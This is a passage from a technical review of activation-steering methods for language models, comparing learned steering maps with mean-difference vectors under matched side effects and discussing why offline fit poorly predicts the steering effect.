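Testing δ itself requires a different kind of shuffling. Luo and colleagues randomly swapped the two members within each pair and recomputed the mean difference. A quarter of the resulting vectors still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. Four of the 320 vectors had a stronger effect than the original, and all four had similarities above 0.8. Because a shuffled control can resemble the original, experimenters should report how similar the two are. For a map, they should compare only the corrections, because the original and shuffled maps share δ.

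Random vectors are a weak control. At layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B, Srivastav's language vector made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. In Luo's experiment, where the interventions disturbed neutral text equally, random vectors had 26% of the real vector's average effect, and vectors with a similarity of about 0.3 to the real one had 73%. Outperforming random vectors therefore does not show that an intervention needs one particular direction.

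### Comparing at an equal side effect

Equal α is unfair because the map's correction adds length to the push, and because pushes of equal length can disturb the output by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker instead compare steering directions at the same side effect on neutral text:

K = average over neutral texts of Σ_v p₀(v) log[p₀(v)/p₁(v)].

Here p₀(v) and p₁(v) are the probabilities of next token v without and with steering. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when steering changes no probability. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, changing the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.020. Doubling the change, to 0.7 and 0.3, gives 0.087, about four times as much.

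Luo and colleagues explain this with an approximation for small pushes. For a push αu,

K ≈ ½α²uᵀFu,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. If a map at α = 1 has four times the K of δ at α = 1, the fair comparison is with δ at about α = 2.

Sadeghi and Becker measured K on 200 Wikipedia sentences at six strengths. They then interpolated the steering effect between the two strengths whose K values lay on either side of the chosen K, using √K, which is roughly proportional to the size of the push when the push is small. Luo and colleagues searched for a strength that gave a K between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. They used only neutral prompts in the search, so no method could gain from tuning its strength on the behaviour score.

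The method makes random controls more informative. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. On questions that a model had originally answered wrongly, with an answer it rarely repeated when asked again, the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random vector with the same K raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. The mean difference also turned 7%, 3% and 1% of previously correct answers into "I don't know".

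*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) also reports KL divided by the size of the effect. This ratio is less suitable for comparing methods at different strengths because, for small pushes, KL grows with α² and the effect with α, so weaker interventions get better ratios.

Sadeghi and Becker point out that interventions with equal K on neutral text can do unequal damage on other text. A map that hardly changes neutral states can have a low K even at an extreme α, so fluency on the steered prompts needs a separate limit. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found the largest divergence in the first few tokens of an answer, so an average over 16 tokens is not comparable with one over a single token.

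### Patching in the true target state

A perfect map would turn each source state into its paired target state. An experimenter who has stored these pairs can test the effect of such a map by patching, which means inserting the target state during the model's run. If patching has no effect at a given layer and position, predicting the target more accurately there will not help.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran this test on two tasks, changing verbs to the past tense with Qwen and translating English to Spanish with Llama. Each correct prompt gave ten worked examples and then a new word. Its shuffled version paired the same answers with the wrong words. The steering vector was a function vector, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads over correct prompts. The researchers edited only the last token of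 each shuffled prompt and measured the gain in the answer margin on 64 new prompts.

The reference run patches in the correct prompt's states at the chosen layer and every later one. This includes the last layer, so the model's output is exactly that of the correct prompt. The resulting gain is set to 1 in the table.

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state at the chosen layer and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
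| Correct state at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference between the two states | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at its tuned strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Random vector of the same length as the tuned one | 0.175 | at most 0.085 |

Inserting the correct state at the chosen layer had almost no effect, so even a map with an R² of 1 would have failed there. The steering vector worked, but it was 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so it did not recreate the state that the model produces on a correct prompt.

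The researchers also tested the mean difference between correct and shuffled states, scaled to the length of the tuned vector. In Qwen, this and two other non-random directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67, higher than the function vector. In Llama, none of the alternatives scored above 0.085. Adding a large vector in any of many directions can thus produce the answer in one model, while another model responds only to a particular direction.

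Shih and colleagues chose the tasks and layers because steering worked well there, so the results do not show how common the pattern is. They also did not patch the earlier tokens, so later layers could still read the shuffled examples from them. Patching more positions might have worked.

A small local edit did work in another experiment. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed one hidden bit of that state by adding a difference between mean hidden states, restricted to 16 directions. In two versions of the task, the model's next step followed from the edited bit in 80% and 91% of tests, compared with about 2% for edits restricted to 16 random directions. One direction was enough for the full effect in the first version, and two were enough in the second.

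Patching is harder in free generation because the stored target states were computed on a fixed text, and the steered model soon generates different text. If the pairs come from running the same words with and without an instruction, the experimenter can run the unsteered model with the instruction on the text generated so far to get a true target state for every new token.

### Separating the words from the stored states

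Steering a model during its first sentence can affect its tenth because the model conditions on the words it has already generated, or because the KV cache still holds traces of the edited states. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) separated these two effects using a steering vector for valence, which is how positive or negative a feeling is. The vector was the difference between mean hidden states on positive and negative passages, with the main directions of variation in neutral text removed.

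In each session, a model wrote six passages about each of two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". The researchers steered the model while it wrote about one zone, then switched steering off and asked it to choose between the two. Under two conditions, they measured the log-probability of choosing the zone it wrote about while steered, minus that of choosing the other zone.

1. Keep the original cache, which contains the effects of steering.
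2. Process exactly the same words again without steering, and use the new cache.

The second margin measures the effect of the words alone. The first margin minus the second measures the effect the steered cache adds. Over 300 sessions with OLMo-2-32B, both effects increased with steering strength.

This first design counts any interaction between the words and the stored states as part of the cache's effect. For example, a positive state might matter only when the words are also positive. A second design therefore used passages written without steering, and applied the vector only while the model reprocessed the passages about one zone. The cache's effect was about as large as before, and the two estimates differed detectably in only three of the models tested, by 11% to 16%. Random vectors of equal length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The cache effect was robust in five of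 seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

The same procedure would help in evaluating maps. Suppose a map makes the model write the first sentence of an answer in French. The model may continue in French because the text so far is French, even if the map has no direct effect on later tokens. Reprocessing the first sentence without steering and continuing from there would show how much the text alone leads the model to keep writing in French.

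### A protocol for comparing ranks

The following protocol tests whether a state-dependent correction improves on δ and how many directions the correction needs. It compares maps of rank 0, 1, 8 and full rank, where rank 0 is the mean difference.

1. **Split the prompts.** Make separate sets for fitting, tuning and two rounds of testing, with all states from one prompt in the same set. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* starts with 256 or 512 held-out problems and runs its full test of 16,000 only if the first results justify it.
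2. **Choose two layers.** On the tuning prompts, patch in true target states at several layers. Patching near the last layer simply copies the output, so take the earliest layer with at least half the maximum effect. Add the layer where δ works best, because Shih's vectors worked at layers where patching did not.
3. **Fit the maps.** Use the same δ for all ranks and fit the corrections by reduced-rank regression, with the penalty on A − I. Choose λ separately for each rank above 0, and record each map's R² on held-out pairs.
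4. **Match the side effect.** Steer from the last prompt token onward, without rescaling. Set the target K to that of δ at a strength where the text stays fluent. Find the α that gives each map the same K, using only neutral text, and repeat at a quarter and four times that K.
5. **Generate.** Write new answers for every condition with the same sampling settings. Include no intervention, a random vector, and several shuffled and random maps at each rank above 0, all except the first matched for K. Run the true target states as an unmatched reference.
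6. **Score.** Measure answer margins, behaviour in free text, fluency and accuracy on an unrelated task. Count the answers that each condition corrects and spoils. For the best map and for δ, reprocess the opening of each answer without steering to separate the effects of the words and the cache.
7. **Confirm.** Pick the best rank in the first round and test it against rank 0 in the second. Sadeghi and Becker set a suitable rule in advance for a similar choice. The winner had to have at least 10% more effect, with a 95% interval for the difference that excluded zero, computed by repeatedly resampling the test items.

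If rank 1 steers better than rank 0 and higher ranks add nothing, one number computed from the state is enough to set the correction. If the full map has the highest R² but steers worse than rank 8, its extra directions improve the prediction of the targets but cause side effects that count towards the allowed limit, without changing the behaviour. If the shuffled full map steers as well as the real one, the simplest explanation is that both pull the state towards μ_t.

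Matching K can require a small α for the full map, which then moves states only part of the way to their predicted targets. Each map should therefore also be run once at α = 1, with its K reported beside the result. A map that outperforms the others only at α = 1 may still be useful, but we can't tell whether its advantage comes from a better correction or a larger disturbance.

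## Does a better offline fit steer better?

### Gain over the mean difference

When source and target states come from the same words with and without an instruction, paired states are often nearly equal, so almost any sensible prediction has a high R². Suppose the target states have a total variance of 100 across all coordinates, ‖δ‖² = 2, and adding δ to each source leaves an average squared error of 4. Copying the source unchanged then has an error of 6, because the average squared distance between paired states is ‖δ‖² plus the error that remains after adding δ.

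| Prediction of the target | Average squared error | R² | Gain over δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the source | 6 | 0.94 | −0.50 |
| Add the mean difference | 4 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Apply a good map | 3 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Apply a poor map | 5 | 0.95 | −0.25 |

Copying the source means not steering at all, yet it has an R² of 0.94. The good map raises R² from 0.96 to only 0.97, but it removes a quarter of the error that δ leaves. The poor map, with an R² of 0.95, predicts worse than the fixed vector. The last column is more informative than R² here:

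gain = 1 − Σ‖yᵢ − T(xᵢ)‖² / Σ‖yᵢ − xᵢ − δ‖².

The sums run over held-out pairs, while δ and the map come from the training pairs. The gain is 1 for a perfect map and 0 for a map with the same error as the mean difference. In the earlier example with four pairs, the squared errors were 5 for the mean difference and 2 for the map, so the gain is 0.6.

The gain measures only the correction, (A − I)(x − μ_s). It is the share of the error left after adding δ to x that the correction predicts, since y − T(x) = (y − x − δ) − (A − I)(x − μ_s). When adding δ leaves little error, the gain becomes noisy, so researchers should report it with an interval computed by resampling whole texts.

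When the map goes from one model to another, x + δ is undefined, so the simplest prediction is the target mean μ_t. R² already measures the improvement over that prediction. The matching control in generation is to insert μ_t instead of the map's output.

A high gain does not guarantee a strong steering effect, because the gain weights every direction of the state equally. Steering can also work without moving the states closer to their targets. Heyman and Vandeputte's best single-layer method steered well even though it left the states at the steered layer farther from the prompted states than they were without intervention.

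### Twenty pairs of models

*Thinking in Different Spaces* compares R² directly with the effect on generated answers. The experiment used five teacher models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four student models with 1 to 3.8 billion, for 20 pairs in total. It had four steps.

1. Both models read the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The researchers stored the last token's state at four depths in each model and scaled it to length one.
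2. For each of the 16 combinations of depths, they fitted a ridge map from teacher states to student states on 70% of the questions and computed R² on the rest.
3. They selected the questions that the teacher had answered correctly and the student had not.
4. They let the student answer these questions again while blending its state h with the teacher's mapped state, h' = (1 − α)h + α‖h‖T(x). They tried eight values of α from 0.25 to 10.

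That gives 128 settings per pair and 2,560 in total. The researchers repeated the sweep on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The correction rate is the share of the selected questions that the student now answered correctly. At each pair's best setting, this rate ranged from 14.0% to 50.0% on TruthfulQA, with a mean of 25.2%, and from 8.5% to 43.3% on GSM8K, with a mean of 25.5%.

The correlation between R² and the correction rate was −0.07. The pair with the best fit, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, had an R² of 0.684, but no teacher corrected more than 16.7% of that student's errors on TruthfulQA. The researchers conclude that a map's accuracy in direction matters more than the variance it explains. However, they report no separate measure of direction, and R² already depends mostly on direction because they scaled all states to length one.

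This design would probably produce a correlation near zero even if a better fit improved steering, because the peak R² values of the 20 pairs all lie between about 0.62 and 0.68. If R² and steering had a correlation of 0.6 across maps of widely varying quality, the correlation would shrink to about 0.07 in a sample where R² varied only a tenth as much. The sample is also small. If the correlation is over the 20 pairs, its 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.38, even ignoring that many pairs share a model.

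Differences between students could also hide an effect of fit. Phi-3-mini had the highest correction rate with four of the five teachers on TruthfulQA, but it was the hardest student to steer on GSM8K. A pair's highest R² and highest correction rate are each taken over many settings, so they may come from different maps.

The correction rates are probably too high because the researchers chose the best of 128 settings on the same questions they used for scoring. If every setting had a true correction rate of 10% and the settings were independent, the best result on 50 questions would average about 22%. The actual settings are not independent, so the inflation would be smaller, but the rates still need to be tested on new questions.

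Counting only questions that the student got wrong is also a problem because it misses correct answers that the intervention spoils. Almost any disturbance can turn some wrong answers into right ones. Sadeghi and Becker saw this in their "I don't know" experiment, on questions where a model's first answer was wrong but at least one of five further samples was right. Random vectors corrected 6%, 6% and 9% of these answers, compared with 11%, 3% and 3% for the mean difference. The groups were small, with 33 to 71 questions each, but the results show that a correction rate means little without a random control.

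*Thinking in Different Spaces* tests sparse maps, rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs, but scores them only by R². For generation, it reports no control in which the student receives a random vector, its own mean state or the mapped state for a different question. All the prompts end with "Answer:", so the mapped states probably have much in common, and what they share might account for some of the corrections.

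The intervention also stays active during generation and appears to insert the same stored vector at every new token. At α = 1, the layers above would then receive almost no information about the text generated so far. This could explain why correction rates dipped at α = 0.8 and α = 1 in several students, and why they fell to zero on GSM8K at α = 0.8 and above. The researchers instead suggest that states used in mathematical reasoning are more fragile.

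The same study could have run a much better test with the maps it had. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had a mean R² of 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions and −3.83 on GSM8K. Maps fitted on GSM8K had a mean R² of 0.26 on GSM8K and −1.73 on TruthfulQA. Steering with both kinds of map on the same questions would have shown whether a very large difference in fit changes the correction rate.

The researchers report only R² for these transfers and infer that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces. But a difference in average states could produce the same scores. If a map keeps predicting states typical of TruthfulQA, and these lie two standard deviations from the mean of the GSM8K states, R² will be about −4 regardless of the directions in which the states vary.

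### From the best probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker asked a related question about single directions within a model. They built a family of directions that runs from a good probe to the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ.

Here Σ_W is the covariance within the two groups of states, averaged over the groups, and each w_λ has length one. When λ is small, w_λ gives little weight to coordinates that vary a lot within a group. As λ grows, w_λ approaches the direction of δ. λ is measured in units of τ, the average within-group variance per coordinate.

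Suppose δ = (1, 1), and within each group the first coordinate has variance 9 and the second has variance 1. At λ = 0 the direction is proportional to (1/9, 1), which gives little weight to the noisy first coordinate. The two group means are 1.05 standard deviations apart along this direction, compared with 0.63 along δ. But steering along it changes mostly the second coordinate, whereas states with and without the concept differ equally in both coordinates on average.

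This study measures offline fit by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it (chance is 0.5). The steering effect is the change in the answer margin on TruthfulQA or, for sentiment in restaurant and shop reviews, in the log-odds of positive words against negative ones. The study compares all directions at the same side effect K on neutral text, using one layer each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

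Directions with λ near τ detected both concepts best, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best at larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ. In the table, an effect of 1 equals that of the mean difference. The last two columns show the effect on one half of the held-out data, using the λ that worked best on the other half.

| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best λ, original texts | Best λ, matched texts |
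|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

For truthfulness with the original texts, the direction that best detects the concept has only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, an intermediate direction seems to steer 27% to 56% better than the mean difference when the directions are computed from the first 120 words of each review. When they are computed from the steering prompts themselves, which contain 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was", the gain disappears in Llama and Gemma and shrinks to 31% in Qwen.

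With matched texts, Gemma is an exception for truthfulness, as the direction at λ = τ beats the mean difference, mostly because the mean difference became weaker. Removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19. More consistently, the best λ for steering was larger than the best λ for reading in all six combinations of model and concept, with either set of texts. In a further sweep over ten layers per model, it was again larger in 59 of 60 cases.

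A simple calculation predicts much of this pattern. Suppose the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along δ. The effect of w_λ relative to δ is then

cos(w_λ, δ) · a_λ/a_δ,

where a_λ and a_δ are the strengths at which the two directions reach the same K. For truthfulness in Llama, this predicts 0.38 at λ = τ and 0.74 at 10τ, and the measured values were 0.21 and 0.74. Over the whole family, predicted and measured effects had correlations between 0.91 and 1.00. Such high values are partly built in, because both curves tend to be low at small λ and must equal 1 at δ. In Gemma the predictions were too low, for example 0.33 instead of 0.64 for truthfulness at λ = τ. Even so, the angle to δ was a better guide to steering than the AUROC was.

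Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to which layer to steer. In Llama, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28. Steering with the mean difference raised the answer margin by 0.333 at layer 14 but by only 0.011 at layer 28, even though its side effect was almost five times as large at layer 28.

The researchers tested directions in these experiments, and they measured margins, not free text. The results are still relevant to learned maps because a regression, like a probe, may use any relation that improves its predictions.

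### Fit and steering across three models

Sadeghi and Becker also fitted ridge maps between the three models on 12,800 neutral texts, then used the maps to carry probes and mean differences from one model to another, each by its own transfer rule. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Carried mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own mean difference at the same K. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe did.

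These percentages overstate the gap. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe that scores near 1 can lose much of its separation between the two groups with little change in AUROC. When the researchers converted AUROC to the distance between the groups in standard deviations, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of that distance, more than the steering share in 9 of 12 comparisons.

The researchers also published each map's R², computed both on neutral text and on the texts used for each concept. Readers can use these values to check whether maps with a higher R² carried steering better.

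| Source and target | R², neutral text | R², truthfulness texts | Effect kept, truthfulness | R², sentiment texts | Effect kept, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.56 | 0.16 | 64% | 0.33 | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.70 | 0.26 | 44% | 0.47 | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.50 | 0.14 | 54% | 0.24 | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.69 | 0.25 | 53% | 0.37 | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.48 | 0.15 | 62% | 0.23 | 70% |
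| Gemma to Qwen | 0.53 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.28 | 81% |

Maps with a better offline fit did not consistently steer better for either concept. For truthfulness, the two maps into Gemma had the highest R² but kept the least of the steering effect. Across the six pairs, the correlation between R² on the truthfulness texts and the effect kept is −0.80. For sentiment, the correlation is 0.11. Pooling all 12 rows gives 0.39, but only because both R² and the effect kept tend to be higher for sentiment.

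Six pairs from three models are too few to establish that a better fit hurts steering. The two maps with the highest R² both lead into Gemma, so the target model may matter more than the map. Maps into the same target don't show a clear relation either. The source with the higher R² on neutral text kept less of the truthfulness effect in all three targets, but more of the sentiment effect in two of them. The differences in R² were at most 0.03.

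The angle between a carried vector and the target's own vector also does not reliably predict how well a map steers, though *Thinking in Different Spaces* proposes accuracy in direction as a better predictor than R². The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but produced 72% and 70% of its effect. According to Sadeghi and Becker, most of the length of Gemma's mean difference probably lies in directions that do not carry the concept. If so, a carried vector can miss those directions and still contain the part that affects steering.

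### Separation between the two sets of states

Some offline measures do predict steering. They describe the source and target states themselves, without any fitted map, and researchers have used three of them:

- **Mean alignment** is the average cosine similarity between δ and the individual differences yᵢ − xᵢ.
- **The discriminability index** d′ is the distance between the two means along δ, in standard deviations: d′ = ‖δ‖² / √(½δᵀΣ_sδ + ½δᵀΣ_tδ).
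- **The signal-to-noise ratio** compares δ with the spread in all directions: ‖δ‖² / (tr Σ_s + tr Σ_t).

If δ = (2, 0) and both sets of states have variances of 1 and 9 in the first and second coordinates, d′ is 2 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.2. Reducing the second variance to 1 in both sets leaves d′ at 2 but raises the signal-to-noise ratio to 1, because only the signal-to-noise ratio depends on variation perpendicular to δ.

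Braun found that separation along δ, like mean alignment, predicted how reliably behaviours could be steered in the 36 multiple-choice datasets. Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well overall, which is another reason not to judge a vector by its closeness to a reference vector.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the comparison to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They computed the measures at every layer on half of each dataset, then used the other half to measure how fast the preference for the desired answer rose with the steering strength α. Depending on the model, this slope had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.63 to 0.82 with mean alignment.

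Differences between datasets explain only part of this relation. After Bhattarai and Alhanai adjusted for the dataset, the signal-to-noise ratio still correlated with the slope at 0.74, though the rank correlation was lower, at 0.56. In artificial data with a known concept direction, the ratio was high when δ pointed close to that direction. They therefore suggest that good separation is a sign that the mean difference points in the right direction.

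Part of the correlation may come from the length of δ. A longer vector makes a larger push at the same α, and ‖δ‖² is the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. Repeating the analysis at equal K would show how much of the correlation remains. The experiments also cover only multiple-choice answers.

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could use d′ to choose which layer to steer. They steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B towards five behaviours, including sycophancy and corrigibility. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 runs per behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes 5, and trying the top three takes 15. The table shows the median share of the best layer's improvement that each shortcut achieved.

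| Task and states used to compute δ | Highest d′ | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

For free text, the researchers excluded settings in which more than three of the 32 responses lacked basic fluency, so the selected layers did not score best by producing nonsense that a judge mistook for the behaviour. The medians do not show some of the shortcut's failures. In the multiple-choice test for hallucination on Gemma, the shortcut with three layers raised the score from 0.32 to 0.76, while the best layer reached 0.96.

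Hundia and colleagues did not compare d′ with a simpler rule, such as always steering at a middle layer. If many layers work nearly equally well, a fixed layer might give much of the same improvement. The top-three method makes its final choice using steering results on validation data, so its success is not due to d′ alone.

The same geometry was less useful for individual answers. After steering, the researchers ran each finished answer through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint between the two means its state fell on. In multiple choice, this identified the model's answer almost perfectly for three behaviours with high d′, but it was little better than chance for sycophancy and survival instinct, where d′ was low. In free text, results were inconsistent across behaviours and models.

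A direction can also steer strongly despite separating the classes poorly. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the mean difference for truthfulness in Gemma had an AUROC of only 0.60, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.34 if the scores are normally distributed. But steering with it raised the answer margin by 0.56 with a small side effect, more than the mean differences with much better separation did in Llama.

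Separation statistics can help a researcher choose a behaviour, a layer or a set of prompts, but not a map, because they are the same for every map fitted on the same states. Mean alignment also indicates how much a correction could improve on δ. If all the differences yᵢ − xᵢ have the same length and their mean alignment is c, adding δ leaves a share 1 − c² of their squared length unexplained. This share is 19% at c = 0.9 and 75% at c = 0.5. A map can therefore improve on δ most when alignment is low, which is also when fixed vectors tend to be unreliable. The gain measures how much of this possible improvement the map achieves on new pairs.

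### Predicting answers instead of states

Hernandez and colleagues compared prediction and editing more directly, using relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. They measured offline fit by what they call faithfulness, which is how often the map's top answer matches the model's own. Relations with higher faithfulness tended to be easier to edit with the inverted map.

This is consistent with the weak results for R², because faithfulness depends only on the top answer, while R² depends on the whole hidden state. An error that leaves the top answer unchanged doesn't affect faithfulness, however much it lowers R², but even a small error that changes the answer counts as a full miss. Faithfulness is therefore closer to what a causal test measures, even though it requires no steering.

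The comparison across relations has a similar weakness to the comparison across students. A relation with only a few possible answers may be easier both to predict and to edit than one with hundreds. Separating the quality of the map from the difficulty of the relation would require comparing several maps for the same relation.

The same applies to steering maps in general. None of these studies varies a map's gain over δ while keeping the model, layer, pairs and δ the same. An experiment could do this by fitting the correction on 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 pairs, with several penalties at each size. The worst fits should have a gain below zero, so the gains would cover a much wider range than the R² values of 0.62 to 0.68 in the teacher–student experiment. The experiment would then steer the same held-out prompts with every map at the same K and plot the effect against the gain.

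If maps with a larger gain in offline fit steered better, that would justify choosing maps by their gain, at least for the behaviour and layer tested. If maps with the same gain had very different steering effects, researchers would need to examine the directions of their errors, since the gain adds up errors in all directions.

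## Why offline fit and causal effect can differ

A learned map can fit stored hidden states much better than δ does and still steer the model no better than δ. Three runs on the same held-out prompts, each compared with δ alone, help explain why.

| Run | Likely cause if this is the first run with too little effect |
|---|---|
| Insert the true target state y into a stored text | Later layers do not use what distinguishes y from x at that position |
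| Insert the prediction T(x) into the same text | The errors lie in directions that matter, the penalty has shrunk the useful part, or T(x) is unlike any state the model produces |
| Apply T at every step while the model writes | The map receives different states from those it was fitted on |

### Sensitivity to different directions

A small change Δ to a hidden state changes an output such as the answer margin by about g·Δ, where g is the gradient of that output with respect to the state. If a map produces T(x) when the true target is y, its error e = y − T(x) therefore shifts the output by about |g·e|. R² depends on ‖e‖², which weights all directions equally. An error perpendicular to g lowers R² as much as an equally long error along g, but barely changes the output.

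Suppose the target states have two independent coordinates with variances 99 and 1, and the output depends only on the second. One map predicts the first coordinate exactly and always gives the mean for the second. Another map does the reverse.

| Map | R² | Input-specific effect transmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts only the first coordinate | 0.99 | None |
| Predicts only the second coordinate | 0.01 | All |

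Both maps match the target mean, so both have the same average effect on the output as adding δ. But with the first map, the output is the same for every input.

A score that weights errors by the gradient would detect this:

R²_g = 1 − Σ(gᵢ·(yᵢ − T(xᵢ)))² / Σ(gᵢ·(yᵢ − ȳ))².

It gives 0 for the first map and 1 for the second. Computing each gᵢ takes one backward pass through the later layers and no text generation.

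The variance of real hidden states can be as concentrated as in the example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens. If a prediction is almost exact along that direction, which holds a share w₁ of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported unexplained share. In Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. The same arithmetic applies to the R² of a learned linear map.

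Removing the dominant direction from both y and T(x) before scoring fixes this. Leaving out each text's first token can be enough. Doing so reduced the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. The gain over δ is less affected when source and target share the same large component, because x + δ already predicts that component. Maps between two models have no such baseline. A map must still get the dominant direction right, because massive activations influence which tokens the model attends to. It therefore makes sense to report the fit both with and without that direction.

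*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) added random perturbations to GPT-2's internal states and measured the change in prediction loss. The change correlated only weakly with the perturbation's length. It correlated better with the gradient estimate |g·Δ|, where g is the loss gradient and Δ the perturbation, especially in later layers and for small perturbations. Perturbations of the same length could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude depending on their direction. From layer 3 onward, the loss was more sensitive to movement along the difference between two real states than along random directions. A map whose error moves one text's state toward another's may therefore do more damage than random noise of the same size.

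Experiments with sparse autoencoders show that either fit or causal effect can differ greatly while the other stays about the same. Olmo and colleagues trained an autoencoder that uses gradients when choosing which features to keep. It reconstructed hidden states about as well as a standard one, but steering with its features raised the probability of the associated tokens more than five times as much on average. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), autoencoders trained for their effect on the model's output reconstructed the directions of hidden states much worse than those trained to reconstruct the states, but damaged the model's predictions about as much. Neither experiment used a steering map.

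Gradients become unreliable for large changes to the hidden state, and steering changes are often large. In that case, it is safer to run the model twice on the same stored text, once with y inserted and once with T(x), and compare the resulting probabilities.

### Shrinkage

Ridge regression multiplies the effect of each principal component by s/(s + k), where s is the component's source variance and k is the penalty λ divided by the number of pairs. With k = 10, a component with variance 100 keeps 91% of its effect, and one with variance 1 keeps 9%.

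This loss can have almost no effect on R². Suppose every target equals its source plus a constant, so the correct A is the identity, and the two coordinates have variances 100 and 1. Ordinary ridge then leaves an average squared error of 0.83 in each coordinate. The total error is 1.65 out of a total variance of 101, so R² is 0.98. But if the output depends only on the second coordinate, the map transmits only 9% of the input-specific effect.

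Penalising A − I instead of A would give the right answer here, but it shrinks the correction. If a behaviour requires a correction along the low-variance coordinate, the map applies only 9% of it and has much the same effect as adding δ alone. Increasing the strength does not fix this. At α = 11, this correction reaches its proper size, but a correction along the other coordinate becomes ten times too large, and the map adds 11δ instead of δ.

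A ridge penalty can weaken a map even though Emneby's ridge probe steered better than the least-squares one. Emneby and colleagues moved states along the probe's direction, whereas a map uses each row of A only to read the source state. The columns of A determine the directions in which the map's output moves.

One can test for shrinkage by regressing the held-out target deviations on the map's contribution from one source component at a time. A slope of 1 means no shrinkage. In the example the slopes would be 1.1 and 11. One can then undo the shrinkage in components with enough data and steer again at the same side effect K. If steering improves while R² barely changes, shrinkage was part of the problem. If steering gets worse, the penalty was probably suppressing noise.

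Shrinkage does not always matter in practice. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) used a penalty that sets many of a map's parameters to values that leave the hidden state unchanged, and shrinks the effect of the rest. They then retrained the remaining parameters without the penalty, which is the usual fix for shrinkage, and saw no improvement.

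### Correlation without use

A map with a rank-one correction (v·(x − μ_s))u can predict held-out pairs well even if the reading vector v or the output direction u is wrong for steering.

The direction u may carry information that later layers do not use. For instance, the target states may vary with question length in a way that is easy to predict from the source states. Predicting this variation raises the map's R², whether or not the variation affects the answer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the same point about probes and therefore combines reading with steering.

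Srivastav's ablation of the language direction suggests a way to check u. For a unit vector u and mean state μ, it replaces the state with

h' = h − ((h − μ)·u)u,

which fixes the component along u at its average and leaves everything else alone. If applying this after the map does not weaken the steering effect, the variation that the map adds along u was not contributing. Removing a random direction provides a control. Even a clear null result needs some caution, because later layers can sometimes compensate for a missing signal.

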